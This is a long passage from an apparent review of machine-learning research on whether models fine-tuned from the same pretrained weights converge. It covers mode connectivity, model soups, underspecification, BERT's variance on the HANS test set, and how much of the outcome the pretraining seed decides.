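Here C is the curvature of the soup's loss along the line, V measures how much the two models' outputs differ where the soup is uncertain, and β rescales the outputs so that confidence matches accuracy. C is positive when the loss is convex along the line, which favours the soup. V always favours the ensemble, but it is small if the models barely differ or the soup is confident. The soup can therefore perform well either because the models lie in a convex basin or because they are nearly the same.

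The second explanation can't account for the gains, because averaging two identical models changes nothing. Wortsman and colleagues found that averaging helped more when the directions in which the two models had moved from the pretrained weights were closer to perpendicular. The models differed enough for averaging to correct some of their errors, but their weights were still compatible. Model soups are good evidence for a shared basin, but they are also evidence against a single shared function.

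*Model Stock* (2024) uses the average of 50 fine-tuned models to estimate their centre, and reports that individual models lie at almost exactly the same distance from it, with a standard deviation below 0.1% of the mean distance. Averages are more accurate the closer they are to the centre, and randomly sampled weights at a similar distance perform comparably.

Geometry explains why averaging moves towards the centre. Suppose each model's weights are the centre plus a deviation of length r. In a space with millions of dimensions, independent deviations are nearly perpendicular, so the average of N models lies about r/√N from the centre. Averaging four models therefore halves the distance. The individual runs all stop on a thin shell around the centre without reaching it.

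### Language models in one region

Gueta, Venezian and colleagues (2023), in *Knowledge is a Region in Weight Space for Finetuned Language Models*, looked for the same arrangement in RoBERTa-base. They fine-tuned it with 20 seeds on each of 12 datasets. The seed determined both the data order and the initial output layer. They then grouped the models by the direction in which their weights had moved from the pretrained weights. The groups matched the datasets with 98% accuracy. Models from further runs on samples of 200 to 3,000 examples still grouped by dataset and not by sample size.

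This clustering shows only that runs on one dataset moved in more similar directions than runs on different datasets. They could still have ended far apart. When Gueta and colleagues used ordinary distance instead of direction, they found no clear clusters. They suspect this is because weights grow during training for reasons unrelated to the task.

In more direct tests of the space between models, they took five models fine-tuned on MNLI, a large dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and mixed all ten pairs. On average, the mixtures performed at least as well as the original models. Random mixtures of several models also did well, which extends the result beyond straight lines between pairs. Performance quickly got worse past the models rather than between them, so the region of good performance is bounded.

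However, the averages could hide a barrier between a particular pair of models. Gueta and colleagues also trained a new output layer for each mixture before testing it, which makes their test easier to pass than one that averages two complete models.

Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, varied the sources of randomness one at a time. They fine-tuned T5-base on MNLI and on a reading task, then tested 24 mixtures between each pair of models. Changing the data order produced no barrier. Adding different random noise to the pretrained weights before each run generally produced none either, so the two starting points need not be identical. The models remained well connected after 10,000, 30,000 and 50,000 steps. They also stayed connected when trained on separate halves of MNLI, which rules out memorizing the same examples as the explanation.

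The result was different for adapters, which are small modules that researchers insert into a pretrained network and train while the rest stays frozen. Two adapters with the same initial weights but different data orders stayed well connected, with a negligible drop in performance near the midpoint between them. Two with different initial weights had a large drop, even though the frozen network was identical.

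Qin and colleagues suggest that training more weights improves connectivity, since the adapters contained only about 2% as many trainable weights as full fine-tuning. Symmetry may also explain the result, because a new adapter's hidden units, unlike those of the pretrained network, have no settled roles, and different random weights can put them in different orders. If so, the result is consistent with the convergence position, provided that the runs also share the initial values of any substantial added part.

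Qin and colleagues repeated each T5 experiment only three times, reported averages, and set no threshold for what counted as connected because they considered the differences obvious. Three repetitions can show the usual outcome but could easily miss an occasional seed that leads to a different solution. In the same paper, they pretrained a RoBERTa model and found that its fine-tuned copies became better connected as pretraining went on.

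A later paper from the same group separates shared ancestry from shared architecture. In *Recyclable Tuning for Continual Pre-training*, Qin, Qian and colleagues (2023) continued pretraining the public RoBERTa-base model on biomedical papers, product reviews, computer science papers and news, one after another. They then fine-tuned the original and each of its descendants on the same chemistry task. Mixtures of the fine-tuned original and any fine-tuned descendant performed almost as well as the two models themselves, with a small drop near an equal mix. Mixtures of the fine-tuned original and a fine-tuned RoBERTa they had pretrained separately performed much worse.

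*Recyclable Tuning* also warns that close weights don't guarantee similar functions. It therefore compares the related models' attention patterns, which show how strongly the network connects each word with the others, and finds them similar. The comparison consisted of looking at a selection of patterns, though, and didn't measure how often the models gave the same answers.

### Wide basins in large language models

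The models in these experiments are small by current standards. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) added increasing amounts of random noise to the weights of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion weights. They then retested the models on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and refusal of harmful requests. Scores stayed almost constant up to a certain amount of noise and then collapsed. Larger models withstood more noise before their scores collapsed, while the scores of a Qwen model with half a billion weights fell gradually.

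Chen and colleagues tested only a few random directions but used a statistical bound to generalize from them. They conclude with 99% confidence that, at one noise level, more than 90% of directions leave Qwen2.5-7B's refusal score unchanged.

If basins widen with scale, two fine-tuning runs should be more likely to stay within one. The experiment doesn't test this, because it moves weights in random directions and fine-tuning doesn't. Suppose only one of a million weights affects the loss, and the loss rises by 500 times the square of the change in that weight. A random step of length 1 typically changes that weight by about 0.001 and raises the loss by 0.0005, while a step of the same length along that weight raises it by 500. Gradients are largest in the directions that affect the loss most, so training can easily find directions that random noise almost always misses.

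When Chen and colleagues searched for the most damaging direction in which to change a model's weights, even a short move destroyed every ability they measured. Fine-tuning directions fell between this worst case and random noise. The direction from Qwen2.5-7B to its official long-context version behaved much like random noise, while the direction from fine-tuning on general instructions had a narrower region of stable performance and a steeper drop. Along the direction from ten steps of training on harmful examples, refusals fell quickly while the other scores held up.

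All these measurements start at one model and move outwards, whereas a test of two seeds would follow the line from one fine-tuned model to the other. That line may well be less likely to cross a region of high loss than the path from the pretrained model to either of them, because subtracting one model's weights from the other's cancels any change that both runs made. But the remaining difference comes from gradient noise, which is also spread unevenly across directions.

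Chen and colleagues' scoring also hides drops in a model's confidence, because it counts each answer only as right or wrong. When they used benchmarks based on the model's probabilities, the landscape was smooth, with no sharp-edged basin. They suggest that mode connectivity may be one cause of the basins they observed, so citing the basins as independent evidence of connectivity would be circular.

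Two other recent papers measure barriers between language models. *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (2026) tests independently trained models after realigning them. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) studies how the choice of training algorithm affects barriers between GPT-2 models of about 30 and 50 million weights. GPT-2 is decoder-only, meaning it generates text one piece at a time, as chatbots do. Neither paper shows whether fine-tuning a large decoder-only model with two different seeds leads to the same basin.

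*System 1&2 Synergy via Dynamic Model Interpolation* (Yang, Si and colleagues, 2026) mixed the parameters of two published versions of Qwen3-4B, one trained to answer directly and the other to reason at length first. These versions differ in far more than their random seed. Averaged over five mathematics benchmarks, the direct model scored 78.4% and the reasoning model 88.2%. An equal mixture scored 85.3%, and one with 70% of the weight on the reasoning model scored 89.9%. Both mixtures beat the correspondingly weighted average of the two models' scores, so accuracy shows no sign of a barrier at these points.

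### From an observation to a "theorem"

To explain why such mixtures work, Yang and colleagues restate the 2020 observation as a "Same-Basin Property" theorem, which they credit to Neyshabur and colleagues. In their version, any two models fine-tuned from one pretrained model stay in the same basin as that model, even if they were trained on different tasks or with different settings. They add as a corollary that the two models are linearly mode connected.

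Neyshabur and colleagues reported what generally happened when they fine-tuned one image network on four tasks. They did not prove that fine-tuned models always share one solution, and that claim conflicts with the barriers that Wortsman and colleagues found at high learning rates.

The proof of the corollary also has a gap. In the proof, a basin is a connected region of low loss, and a line between two points in the basin stays inside it "assuming" that the basin is approximately convex nearby. The conclusion depends almost entirely on that assumption, because a connected region can curve. For example, the two-weight loss L(x, y) = (x² + y² − 1)² is at its minimum of zero everywhere on a circle of radius 1. The points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) are both on this circle, but the loss at their midpoint, (0, 0), is 1. For two points only 10 degrees apart on the circle, the loss at the midpoint is about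 0.00006, because the circle is nearly straight over such a short distance. The proof gives no way to tell whether two real models are close enough for the same to be true of them.

If we define a basin as convex, as Neyshabur and colleagues do, the corollary is true almost by definition. But the "theorem" then becomes the claim that every pair of fine-tuned models lies in a common convex region, which is what experiments have to establish.

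As evidence, Yang and colleagues report that the weights of the two Qwen models have a cosine similarity above 0.99 in every layer, where 1 means they point in the same direction. They take this as a sign of linear mode connectivity. But the score is high mainly because both models still contain most of the pretrained weights. If two runs each changed the weights by 10% of their original length, in directions perpendicular to the original weights and to each other, the cosine similarity would still be 1/1.01, or about 0.99. Gueta and colleagues avoided this problem by subtracting the pretrained weights first.

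The accuracy of the mixtures is much better evidence than the cosine or the theorem, because it comes from testing the models between the two endpoints. Juneja and colleagues used the same kind of test on text classifiers that they had fine-tuned from a single copy of BERT on the same task, and they found barriers between some of them, which is a counterexample to the theorem as stated.

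## The case that fine-tuned models diverge in what they learn

Juneja and colleagues found barriers between MNLI classifiers that they had taken from an earlier experiment. That experiment had already shown that the models give very different answers on unfamiliar sentences. The case for divergence starts from those differences, which the barriers may explain.

### One hundred copies of BERT

McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, changing only the random seed, which set the order of the training examples and the initial weights of the new output layer. In MNLI, the model has to decide whether the first sentence in a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. For instance, "Finally she turned back to him" implies "She turned to him".

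The 100 models largely converged on inputs like those they were trained on. On new MNLI pairs, they scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and two models agreed on 93.1% of the pairs on average. Two models of this accuracy would agree on at most about 73% if their errors were unrelated. All 100 models were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 test pairs and wrong on 526.

McCoy, Min and Linzen then ran the same models on HANS, a test set that *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced to detect shortcuts. One is the lexical overlap heuristic, which assumes that a sentence implies any other sentence made up of its words. Two narrower shortcuts apply only when the shared words form an unbroken sequence (inferring "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced") or a complete grammatical unit (inferring "The artist slept" from "If the artist slept, the actor ran").

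HANS contains 1,000 sentence pairs from each of 30 templates. In half of the templates, the shortcuts give the right answer. For example, "The lawyer was advised by the actor" implies "The actor advised the lawyer". The shortcuts give the wrong answer in the other half, so a model that always follows them scores 100% on the first half and 0% on the second, while guessing scores about 50% on both. The vocabulary keeps the sentences plausible, so a model can't succeed by rejecting odd statements. Three linguists who had not seen the set before averaged 97%.

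All 100 models were nearly always right where the shortcuts work. They differed most on pairs where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer:

| Kind of pair | Example (the first sentence does not imply the second) | Lowest | Highest | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | The doctor visited the lawyer. The lawyer visited the doctor. | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Preposition | The tourist by the manager saw the artists. The artists saw the manager. | 4% | 76% | 41% |
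| Relative clause | The actors saw the author who the judge advised. The author saw the judge. | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunction | The doctors saw the athlete and the judge. The athlete saw the judge. | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive | The student was stopped by the doctor. The student stopped the doctor. | 0% | 4% | 1% |

On the subject-object swap, which requires only basic grammar, accuracy ranged from 0.0% to 66.2%. Across all five kinds, it ranged from 5% to 55%. Regardless of seed, however, every model failed on passives, and the models were more alike on the pairs that target the two narrower shortcuts.

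Part of the range may come from how HANS is built. The 1,000 pairs from one template are very similar, so a small change in a model's tendency to answer "implies" can flip hundreds of answers at once. The models do behave differently, but a 66-point gap on one template doesn't necessarily mean that their internal workings differ as much.

### When the data leave the rule open

Models that agree so well on MNLI can disagree on such simple sentences because few MNLI examples contradict the lexical overlap heuristic. Among the 392,702 training pairs, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen found 2,158 that support the heuristic and only 261 that contradict it. If contradicting pairs are equally rare in the test set, a model that gets all of them wrong loses less than 0.1 percentage points of accuracy. In 133 of the 261, only the first sentence has a negation ("I don't care", "I care"), so a model can handle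 them with a separate rule about negation and keep the heuristic.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) defines a training process as underspecified if it could return many different models that do equally well on new data like the training data. If those models follow different rules, which rule a user gets depends on chance.

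D'Amour and colleagues' simplest example is an epidemic forecast. The model has two unknowns: the rate β at which an infected person infects others, and the average number of days D that the person stays infectious. Early on, when nearly everyone is still susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case numbers determine this difference but not β or D separately. An illness with β = 0.2 and D = 10 grows at 0.1 per day, and so does one with β = 0.6 and D = 2, so both fit the early data equally well. But the model predicts that about 15% of the population will be infected at the peak of the 10-day illness, against about 1.5% for the 2-day illness. When D'Amour and colleagues fitted such a model by gradient descent, the forecast depended on the starting value of D.

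Training data can also cause the same error in every run. D'Amour and colleagues mention a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. That kind of flaw should appear in every copy of the model, whereas underspecification makes the copies differ. The HANS results look like a mixture of the two. The average score on the lexical overlap pairs was 28%, far below chance, which suggests that training on MNLI leads most runs to use the shortcut. But the wide spread of scores suggests that the training data doesn't determine how heavily each run relies on it.

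BERT probably had the grammatical knowledge to do better. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen note that it does well on tests of subject-verb agreement, which require telling subject from object. They conclude that MNLI's examples didn't make clear how this knowledge applies to inference. McCoy, Min and Linzen describe the same situation as a loss surface with many equally attractive local minima, where the initial weights and the data order can easily change which one a run reaches.

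Defenders of convergence can object that the training data barely constrain the rules these tests probe, and that better data would make the runs agree. There is good evidence for the second claim. When McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training set, BERT did very well on HANS without losing accuracy on MNLI. *Do Language Models Know What Not to Say?* (2026) reports a similar result with GPT-2. All five seeds fine-tuned on text meant to strengthen a grammatical preference shifted towards it, by 0.66 to 0.84 on the paper's scale, and all five fine-tuned on text meant to weaken it shifted away from it, by 0.38 to 0.49.

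But this remedy requires someone to know in advance which rule the data leave undetermined, and it helps little beyond the cases added. When McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen included passives in the training data whose second sentence doesn't follow from the first, but withheld those where it does, BERT got 0% of the withheld ones right, probably because it had learned to reject all passives. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing directly for any behaviour that matters, since accuracy on familiar data can't guarantee it.

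Discouraging a shortcut doesn't determine what a model learns instead, either. In *UNMASK* (2026), an ordinary BERT model scored 9.5% on the lexical overlap pairs where the shortcut fails. A method for finding and counteracting shortcuts raised the average to 54.3% over three seeds, but with a spread of ±18.9 points, compared with 0.3 points on MNLI.

### Beyond one test set

D'Amour and colleagues repeated the HANS experiment with a larger version of BERT, fine-tuning each of five pretrained copies with 20 seeds. MNLI accuracy stayed between 83.4% and 84.4% and had almost no correlation with HANS accuracy (rank correlation 0.07). These models also differed in their pretraining seed, so fine-tuning alone does not explain the overall spread.

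Another of their experiments isolates fine-tuning better. They fine-tuned a single pretrained copy 20 times to rate how similar two sentences are. The main pattern in how the runs' ratings differed accounted for 22% of the variation, and at its extremes it followed gender stereotypes about jobs. Some runs treated "a woman" and "a mechanic" as a poor match and others did not. The runs differed systematically, which random errors on individual sentences would not produce.

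Image models also diverge, although Neyshabur and colleagues usually found them in the same basin. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned a large image network on ImageNet 30 times from the same pretrained weights, changing the random seed and how the output layer was initialized. Accuracy on ImageNet was 86.2%, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 points. On ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual settings, it was 52.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. Two runs disagreed on 25% of the ObjectNet pictures, compared with 9% of the ImageNet pictures from the same classes. More disagreement is expected on a harder test, but accuracy also varied more between runs than it would if errors were randomly distributed.

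Ten copies of a model pretrained on ImageNet were fine-tuned to detect eye disease in retinal scans. Their results varied more on scans from a camera type absent from the training data. Two of the copies had nearly identical calibration (the match between a model's confidence and how often it is right) on every familiar camera type but clearly different calibration on the new one.

Accuracy varies far less between fine-tuned copies in the image experiments than on HANS. The image experiments support the claim that unfamiliar inputs expose differences between copies, but they don't show that the copies learned different rules.

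### Separate basins in BERT

Juneja and colleagues compared the weights of the 100 BERT models, which none of these experiments did. They began with the five best and the five worst on the HANS lexical overlap pairs. The loss on ordinary MNLI pairs rose little or not at all along the line between the weights of two of the best models, or two of the worst, but it rose clearly between a good model and a bad one.

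To group all 100 models, they introduced a stricter measure than the loss barrier. The barrier compares each mixture only with the two end models, so it can miss a rise in loss partway along the line between them. Suppose the loss starts at 0.50 at one end, drops to 0.30 a quarter of the way along, rises to 0.45 in the middle, drops again to 0.30 and returns to 0.50. No mixture is worse than the end models, so the barrier is zero, even though the line crosses two valleys with a ridge between them.

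The convexity gap detects the ridge by measuring the barrier on every stretch of the line and taking the largest:

CG(w1, w2) = sup over u, v on the line from w1 to w2 of B(u, v)

In the example, the stretch between the two low points has a barrier of 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15, which is the convexity gap. The gap can never be smaller than the barrier of the whole line, because the whole line is one of the stretches.

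Juneja and colleagues estimated the gap for each pair of models by testing mixtures of the two at intervals of one tenth on 512 MNLI examples. They applied spectral clustering, which treats models with small gaps as strongly linked and divides them where the links are weakest. Clustering always returns groups, even when no real ones exist, but a map of all the gaps also showed blocks. The ordinary barrier gave weaker clusters, but plain distance between the weights gave strong ones, so the grouping doesn't depend on the new measure.

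The method put 12 of the 100 MNLI models in a separate cluster. Juneja and colleagues repeated the analysis with 100 models fine-tuned on QQP to identify duplicate questions and 48 fine-tuned on CoLA to judge whether a sentence is acceptable English. They tested the QQP models out of distribution on PAWS, which contains questions with rearranged words, and the CoLA models on sentences from linguistics papers that the training data didn't cover.

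| Task | Test inputs | Score used | Larger cluster | Smaller cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | familiar | accuracy | 84.4% | 83.9% |
| MNLI | HANS lexical overlap | accuracy | 30.1% | 9.6% |
| QQP | familiar | F1 | 0.879 | 0.872 |
| QQP | PAWS | F1 | 0.436 | 0.424 |
| CoLA | familiar | correlation with correct labels | 0.601 | 0.600 |
| CoLA | unfamiliar | correlation with correct labels | 0.537 | 0.576 |

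(F1 combines how many of the true duplicates a model finds with how many of its claimed duplicates are real. A perfect score is 1.)

Only MNLI shows a large difference in behaviour. Both QQP clusters do poorly on PAWS, with a gap of 0.012 between them, and Juneja and colleagues concede that the rules PAWS tests may not be what separates them. The smaller CoLA cluster is a single model, which did better than all the others on unfamiliar sentences. One run in 48 shows that an exception can happen, but it isn't enough to establish how often or why exceptions happen.

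Even on MNLI, the clusters explain only part of the spread that McCoy, Min and Linzen found. Lexical overlap scores had a standard deviation of 11 points in the larger cluster, compared with 12 across all 100 models. By these figures, the difference between the clusters accounts for roughly 30% of the variance, and most of the rest lies within the larger cluster. Models near the boundary between clusters also behave a little more like those on the other side.

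A small experiment can easily miss a rare second cluster. With 12 models in one cluster and 88 in the other, only about 21% of random pairs contain one model from each. If T5 had the same split, each of Qin and colleagues' experiments would have had about a 50% chance of never pairing models from different clusters in its three repetitions.

### What might separate the clusters

The barriers could come from the models having the same units in different orders. Juneja and colleagues checked this by applying the matching methods of Ainsworth and colleagues to the units within each of BERT's attention heads. The best match they found was the existing order, which makes reordering an unlikely explanation, though they acknowledge that a better permutation could exist.

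They also tested whether the models in the smaller cluster simply sit at sharper minima, where small changes in the weights raise the loss quickly. Sharpness was a much weaker predictor of HANS scores than cluster membership.

Their explanation is that models in the smaller cluster treat a sentence as an unordered set of words, while those in the larger one take grammar into account and adopt the shortcut about complete grammatical units. Consistent with this, models in the smaller cluster tended to do better on the HANS pairs where that shortcut fails. But a model that only checked for shared words would accept those pairs too. It could still reject many of them if it also treated words such as "if" and "unless" as signs that the second sentence doesn't follow. The experiment didn't test for this, so their name for the strategy, "bag of words", is best taken as a rough description.

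Juneja and colleagues found that curved paths through weight space still connect the two kinds of model, and that the MNLI loss stayed almost constant along them. The loss on the lexical overlap pairs rose along the way, so the paths passed through models that do about equally well on MNLI but worse on HANS. Behaviour on HANS can therefore vary widely among models with the same MNLI loss, which is a form of underspecification.

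Juneja and colleagues looked at whether longer training moves models from the smaller cluster into the larger one, comparing QQP models at three stages of fine-tuning. Some models near the boundary of the smaller cluster drifted towards the larger one, while those near the centre of either cluster moved closer to that centre as training went on. But the runs made only three passes through the data, and the behavioural difference on QQP is small, so the result may not hold for much longer runs or for MNLI.

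*Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) found less stability in language models trained from scratch on a grammatical task. Training loss and in-distribution accuracy were stable and similar across seeds. Out-of-distribution accuracy settled in runs that committed to a single rule, but fluctuated in runs that alternated between competing rules. Among the fluctuating runs, a difference between two seeds may depend on when training stops. Because these models weren't pretrained, the result doesn't directly contradict the one for BERT.

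### Different rules or worse models

The 12 models in the smaller MNLI cluster also score about half a percentage point lower on MNLI. The gap is small, but models within a cluster differ so little that it amounts to 2.5 standard deviations. Perhaps these models learned the same rule as the larger cluster less well, rather than learning a different one.

Juneja and colleagues raise this objection and give three replies. First, all 12 models fall at least 1.3 standard deviations below the larger cluster's average on the lexical overlap pairs, but as little as 1 below its average on MNLI, so the clusters overlap less on HANS. Second, models with higher MNLI accuracy tend to do worse on the pairs where the grammatical shortcut fails, which general quality can't explain. Third, the CoLA outlier is average on familiar sentences but the best on unfamiliar ones.

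The comparison of standard deviations is the weakest reply, because its result depends on which statistic is used. Comparing the two clusters' averages reverses the result, with a gap of 2.5 standard deviations on MNLI and 1.86 on HANS. The CoLA reply rests on one model. The opposite trend on the grammatical pairs is more convincing, since a model that was simply worse overall should do worse on both tests. The objection largely succeeds on QQP, because Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary accuracy predicts the convexity gaps between models better than PAWS does. They add that they measured accuracy and convexity gaps on the same validation examples, which may exaggerate the link. Clusters based on the training loss also predicted HANS scores.

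The objection is about what the clusters mean. Even if the 12 models are worse than the rest, fine-tuning from the same pretrained weights still left a barrier between the two groups. A user who checked only MNLI accuracy would see a difference of half a point, although the difference on HANS is twenty points.

### Newer and larger models

The version of BERT that McCoy, Min and Linzen used has only about 110 million weights, but larger models still rely on the shortcuts. In *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026), a Llama model with 8 billion weights got 98.9% of the HANS pairs right when the second sentence follows from the first, and 42.3% when it doesn't. A Qwen model with 7 billion weights scored 99.5% and 43.4%. On the pairs where the second sentence doesn't follow, both models did far better than the early BERT models but still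 worse than guessing. With only one score per model, we can't tell whether another seed would have done better.

Accuracy on familiar inputs is stable when the fine-tuning dataset is large, but models fine-tuned on little data can diverge even on these inputs. For RoBERTa-large, Zhou and colleagues found that accuracy across five seeds had a variance of 0.07 on QQP and 12.83 on COPA, a much smaller reasoning dataset.

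*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* is a closer recent parallel in design. It fine-tuned language models on the same instructions with three seeds to measure how much their cognitive biases depend on the seed. According to the paper, comparisons across several seeds are rare for large models because fine-tuning them is expensive. With only three seeds, a study would miss a cluster containing 12% of runs about two-thirds of the time.

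The evidence that fine-tuned models end up in separate basins is narrower than the evidence that they behave differently. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* cites the BERT result as showing that linear mode connectivity can fail outside computer vision. It also cites work suggesting that unconnected models rely on different attributes of their inputs. But Juneja and colleagues found no clear clusters in RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer. The clusters in BERT also largely disappeared when they trained the output layer before the rest of the network.

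## The case that the pretraining run decides the outcome

The contrast between BERT and RoBERTa suggests that how much fine-tuned models diverge may depend on the pretrained model. Pretraining also has a seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the data. Most fine-tuning research starts from one public copy of a pretrained model, so it can't show what another pretraining seed would have produced. Yang and Park argue that models fine-tuned from one pretrained model largely converge, but that chance during pretraining determines which solution they reach.

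### A lottery among 278 models

In the city experiment described earlier, Yang and Park knew the map a model should learn. Their pretraining text consists of short statements from seven geometric tasks, such as "dist(p_6400, p_8995)=728". The text identifies each city by a code and never gives its coordinates, so a model has to infer the cities' locations from how they relate to each other.

They pretrained the same six-layer Transformer 278 times, for 656,000 steps each time, changing only the pretraining seed. They then fine-tuned every model on the angle task, whose out-of-distribution problems mix cities from the Americas with cities from the rest of the world. An answer within 10 degrees counts as correct.

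The models' final pretraining losses were within 5% of each other, but their out-of-distribution accuracy after fine-tuning ranged from 0.07 to 0.50. Random guessing scores 0.06, and always giving the most common angle scores 0.10, so the weakest models had learned nothing useful for the mixed problems. Yang and Park counted a model as generalizing only if it scored above 0.205, a threshold they set just above the best result from models whose pretraining had never related the two groups of cities. Only 62 of the 278 models passed. Yang and Park labeled the other 216 "bad" and sorted those that passed into 47 "boundary" models, which scored up to 0.30, 12 "good" models, which scored up to 0.40, and 3 "super" models, which scored higher.

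Pretraining loss poorly predicted which group a model fell into. Models with lower loss did somewhat better (correlation −0.41), but the 27 with the lowest loss included only 2 of the 15 good and super models, about as many as a random 27 would. Yang and Park also fine-tuned 266 of the runs from the point where each first reached the same loss. Accuracy still ranged from 0.08 to 0.45 and correlated strongly (0.84) with the results from the finished models.

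### Splitting the variance between two seeds

Each of these 278 scores comes from one fine-tuning run, and all the runs used the same fine-tuning seed. Comparing the two seeds requires fine-tuning several pretrained models several times each. An invented example with three models shows how to divide the variance:

| Pretrained model | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
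| B | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.30 |

Runs in the same row differ only in their fine-tuning seed. The variance within each row is (0.06² + 0² + 0.06²)/2 = 0.0036, and the variance of the three means is (0.1² + 0² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.01. Part of the variance between means is due to fine-tuning, because averaging three runs doesn't remove all of the variation between them. Subtracting that part, 0.0036/3 = 0.0012, leaves 0.0088 for the pretraining seed. The pretraining seed's share of the total variance is 0.0088/(0.0088 + 0.0036), or about 71%.

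Yang and Park first used seven pretrained models and fourteen fine-tuning seeds, and the pretraining seed explained 89.9% of the variance. But they had picked the seven models to cover the whole range of scores, which inflates the figure. In a second experiment, they picked 43 pretrained models at random and fine-tuned each with ten seeds. This gave a fairer estimate of 73.6%. The standard deviation was 0.036 between pretrained models and 0.021 between fine-tuning runs of one model.

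It may still understate the effect of fine-tuning. The fine-tuning seed set only the data order, because these models, unlike a BERT classifier, need no new output layer. Yang and Park also scored each run by the best out-of-distribution accuracy it reached during fine-tuning, which hides any later decline.

The overall share also conceals large differences between groups. These are the scores of the seven models across their fourteen fine-tuning seeds:

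| Group | Lowest | Median | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super | 0.336 | 0.392 | 0.446 |
| Good | 0.315 | 0.342 | 0.355 |
| Boundary | 0.169 | 0.228 | 0.347 |
| Boundary | 0.139 | 0.231 | 0.308 |
| Boundary | 0.093 | 0.129 | 0.308 |
| Bad | 0.049 | 0.060 | 0.098 |
| Bad | 0.066 | 0.084 | 0.098 |

The super and good models passed the 0.205 threshold with every fine-tuning seed, and the bad ones never did. All three boundary models passed with some seeds and failed with others, so models fine-tuned from the same weights diverged in whether they generalized.

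Boundary models make up 17% of the 278 models, but this share is uncertain because Yang and Park assigned the groups from a single fine-tuning run. One of the three boundary models in the table had a median of 0.129, so at least half of its runs would have put it in the bad group. Some of the 216 bad models might likewise have passed with another seed.

### Neither initialization nor data order alone

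A pretraining seed might be lucky because of its initial weights or its data order. To separate the two, Yang and Park took ten seeds and paired the initial weights of each with the data orders of the other nine. They pretrained and fine-tuned a model for each of the 90 combinations.

The initial weights of high-scoring seeds did not tend to do well with other data orders, which suggests that the weights were not the source of the high scores. The correlation between a seed's original score and the average score of its initial weights with other data orders was −0.12. For its data order with other initial weights, the correlation was 0.02. The initial weights of the best original seed averaged only 0.15 with other data orders, and its data order averaged 0.18 with other initial weights. The best new combination scored 0.36, higher than either of the two seeds it came from, which had scored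 0.30 and 0.25.

A good result therefore seems to depend on the particular combination of initial weights and data order, and changing either may amount to a new random draw. This fits the sensitivity to tiny early changes that Altıntaş and colleagues found in an image network. But ten seeds give only a rough estimate of a correlation. A true correlation of 0.5 would be compatible with either result, so the initial weights or the data order could still have a moderate effect of their own.

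### A more even split in BERT

In *The MultiBERTs* (2021), which preceded Yang and Park's work, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues pretrained BERT 25 times with different seeds and fine-tuned each model five times per task. Such experiments are rare because they require so much computing. Each pretraining run took about four and a half days on 16 of Google's specialized chips.

Sellam and colleagues measured how often two fine-tuned models gave the same answer, both when they came from one pretrained model and when they came from two. We can split these figures in much the same way as the scores above. For a yes-or-no question, the chance that two runs disagree is twice the variance of their answers, so the extra disagreement between different pretrained models shows how much of the variance comes from the pretraining seed. On MNLI, for example, models disagree on 6.4% of items if they share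 a pretrained model and 9.9% if they don't, and 1 − 6.4/9.9 is about 35%. (MNLI has three possible answers, but the ratio works in the same way.)

| Test set | Agreement, same pretrained model | Agreement, different pretrained models | Share of variance from pretraining seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 93.6% | 90.1% | 35% |
| HANS, where the shortcuts fail | 88.3% | 81.9% | 35% |
| CoLA | 91.5% | 89.7% | 17% |
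| QQP | 95.0% | 94.1% | 15% |
| RTE (a small inference dataset) | 74.3% | 73.0% | 5% |

On all five test sets, most of the disagreement between fine-tuned models arises even when they share pretrained weights. Unfamiliar inputs magnify the effects of both the pretraining seed and the fine-tuning seed. Sellam and colleagues stress that pairs with different pretrained weights disagree more than pairs with the same weights, and that this gap widens from 3.5 points to 6.4 on HANS. Disagreement between models with the same weights grows in the same proportion, however, so the pretraining seed's share doesn't change.

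This doesn't directly contradict the 73.6% that Yang and Park found, because they split the variance in overall accuracy rather than in individual answers. When fine-tuning noise makes some answers right and others wrong, the changes partly cancel out in overall accuracy, but a steady difference between pretrained models remains. Overall accuracy on these HANS pairs varied by nearly 20 percentage points depending on the pretraining seed. Still, the BERT results don't support the general claim that fine-tuned copies of one model agree and only the pretraining run matters.

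Sellam and colleagues found a stronger effect of pretraining on gender bias. They measured the correlation between a model's guesses about whom a pronoun refers to and the real gender balance of occupations. It ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7 across the 25 models. When they averaged five runs per pretrained model, the averages had a standard deviation of 0.11, compared with an expected 0.05 if the pretraining seed had no effect.

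However, BERT stayed frozen in this experiment, and only a small classifier on top of it was trained. The representation couldn't change, so we would expect the pretraining seed to matter more than in full fine-tuning. Using only five runs per model also seems to have exaggerated some of the differences. When Sellam and colleagues trained 25 more classifiers for each of five pretrained models, the results for four of the models moved closer together, and only one model clearly stood apart.

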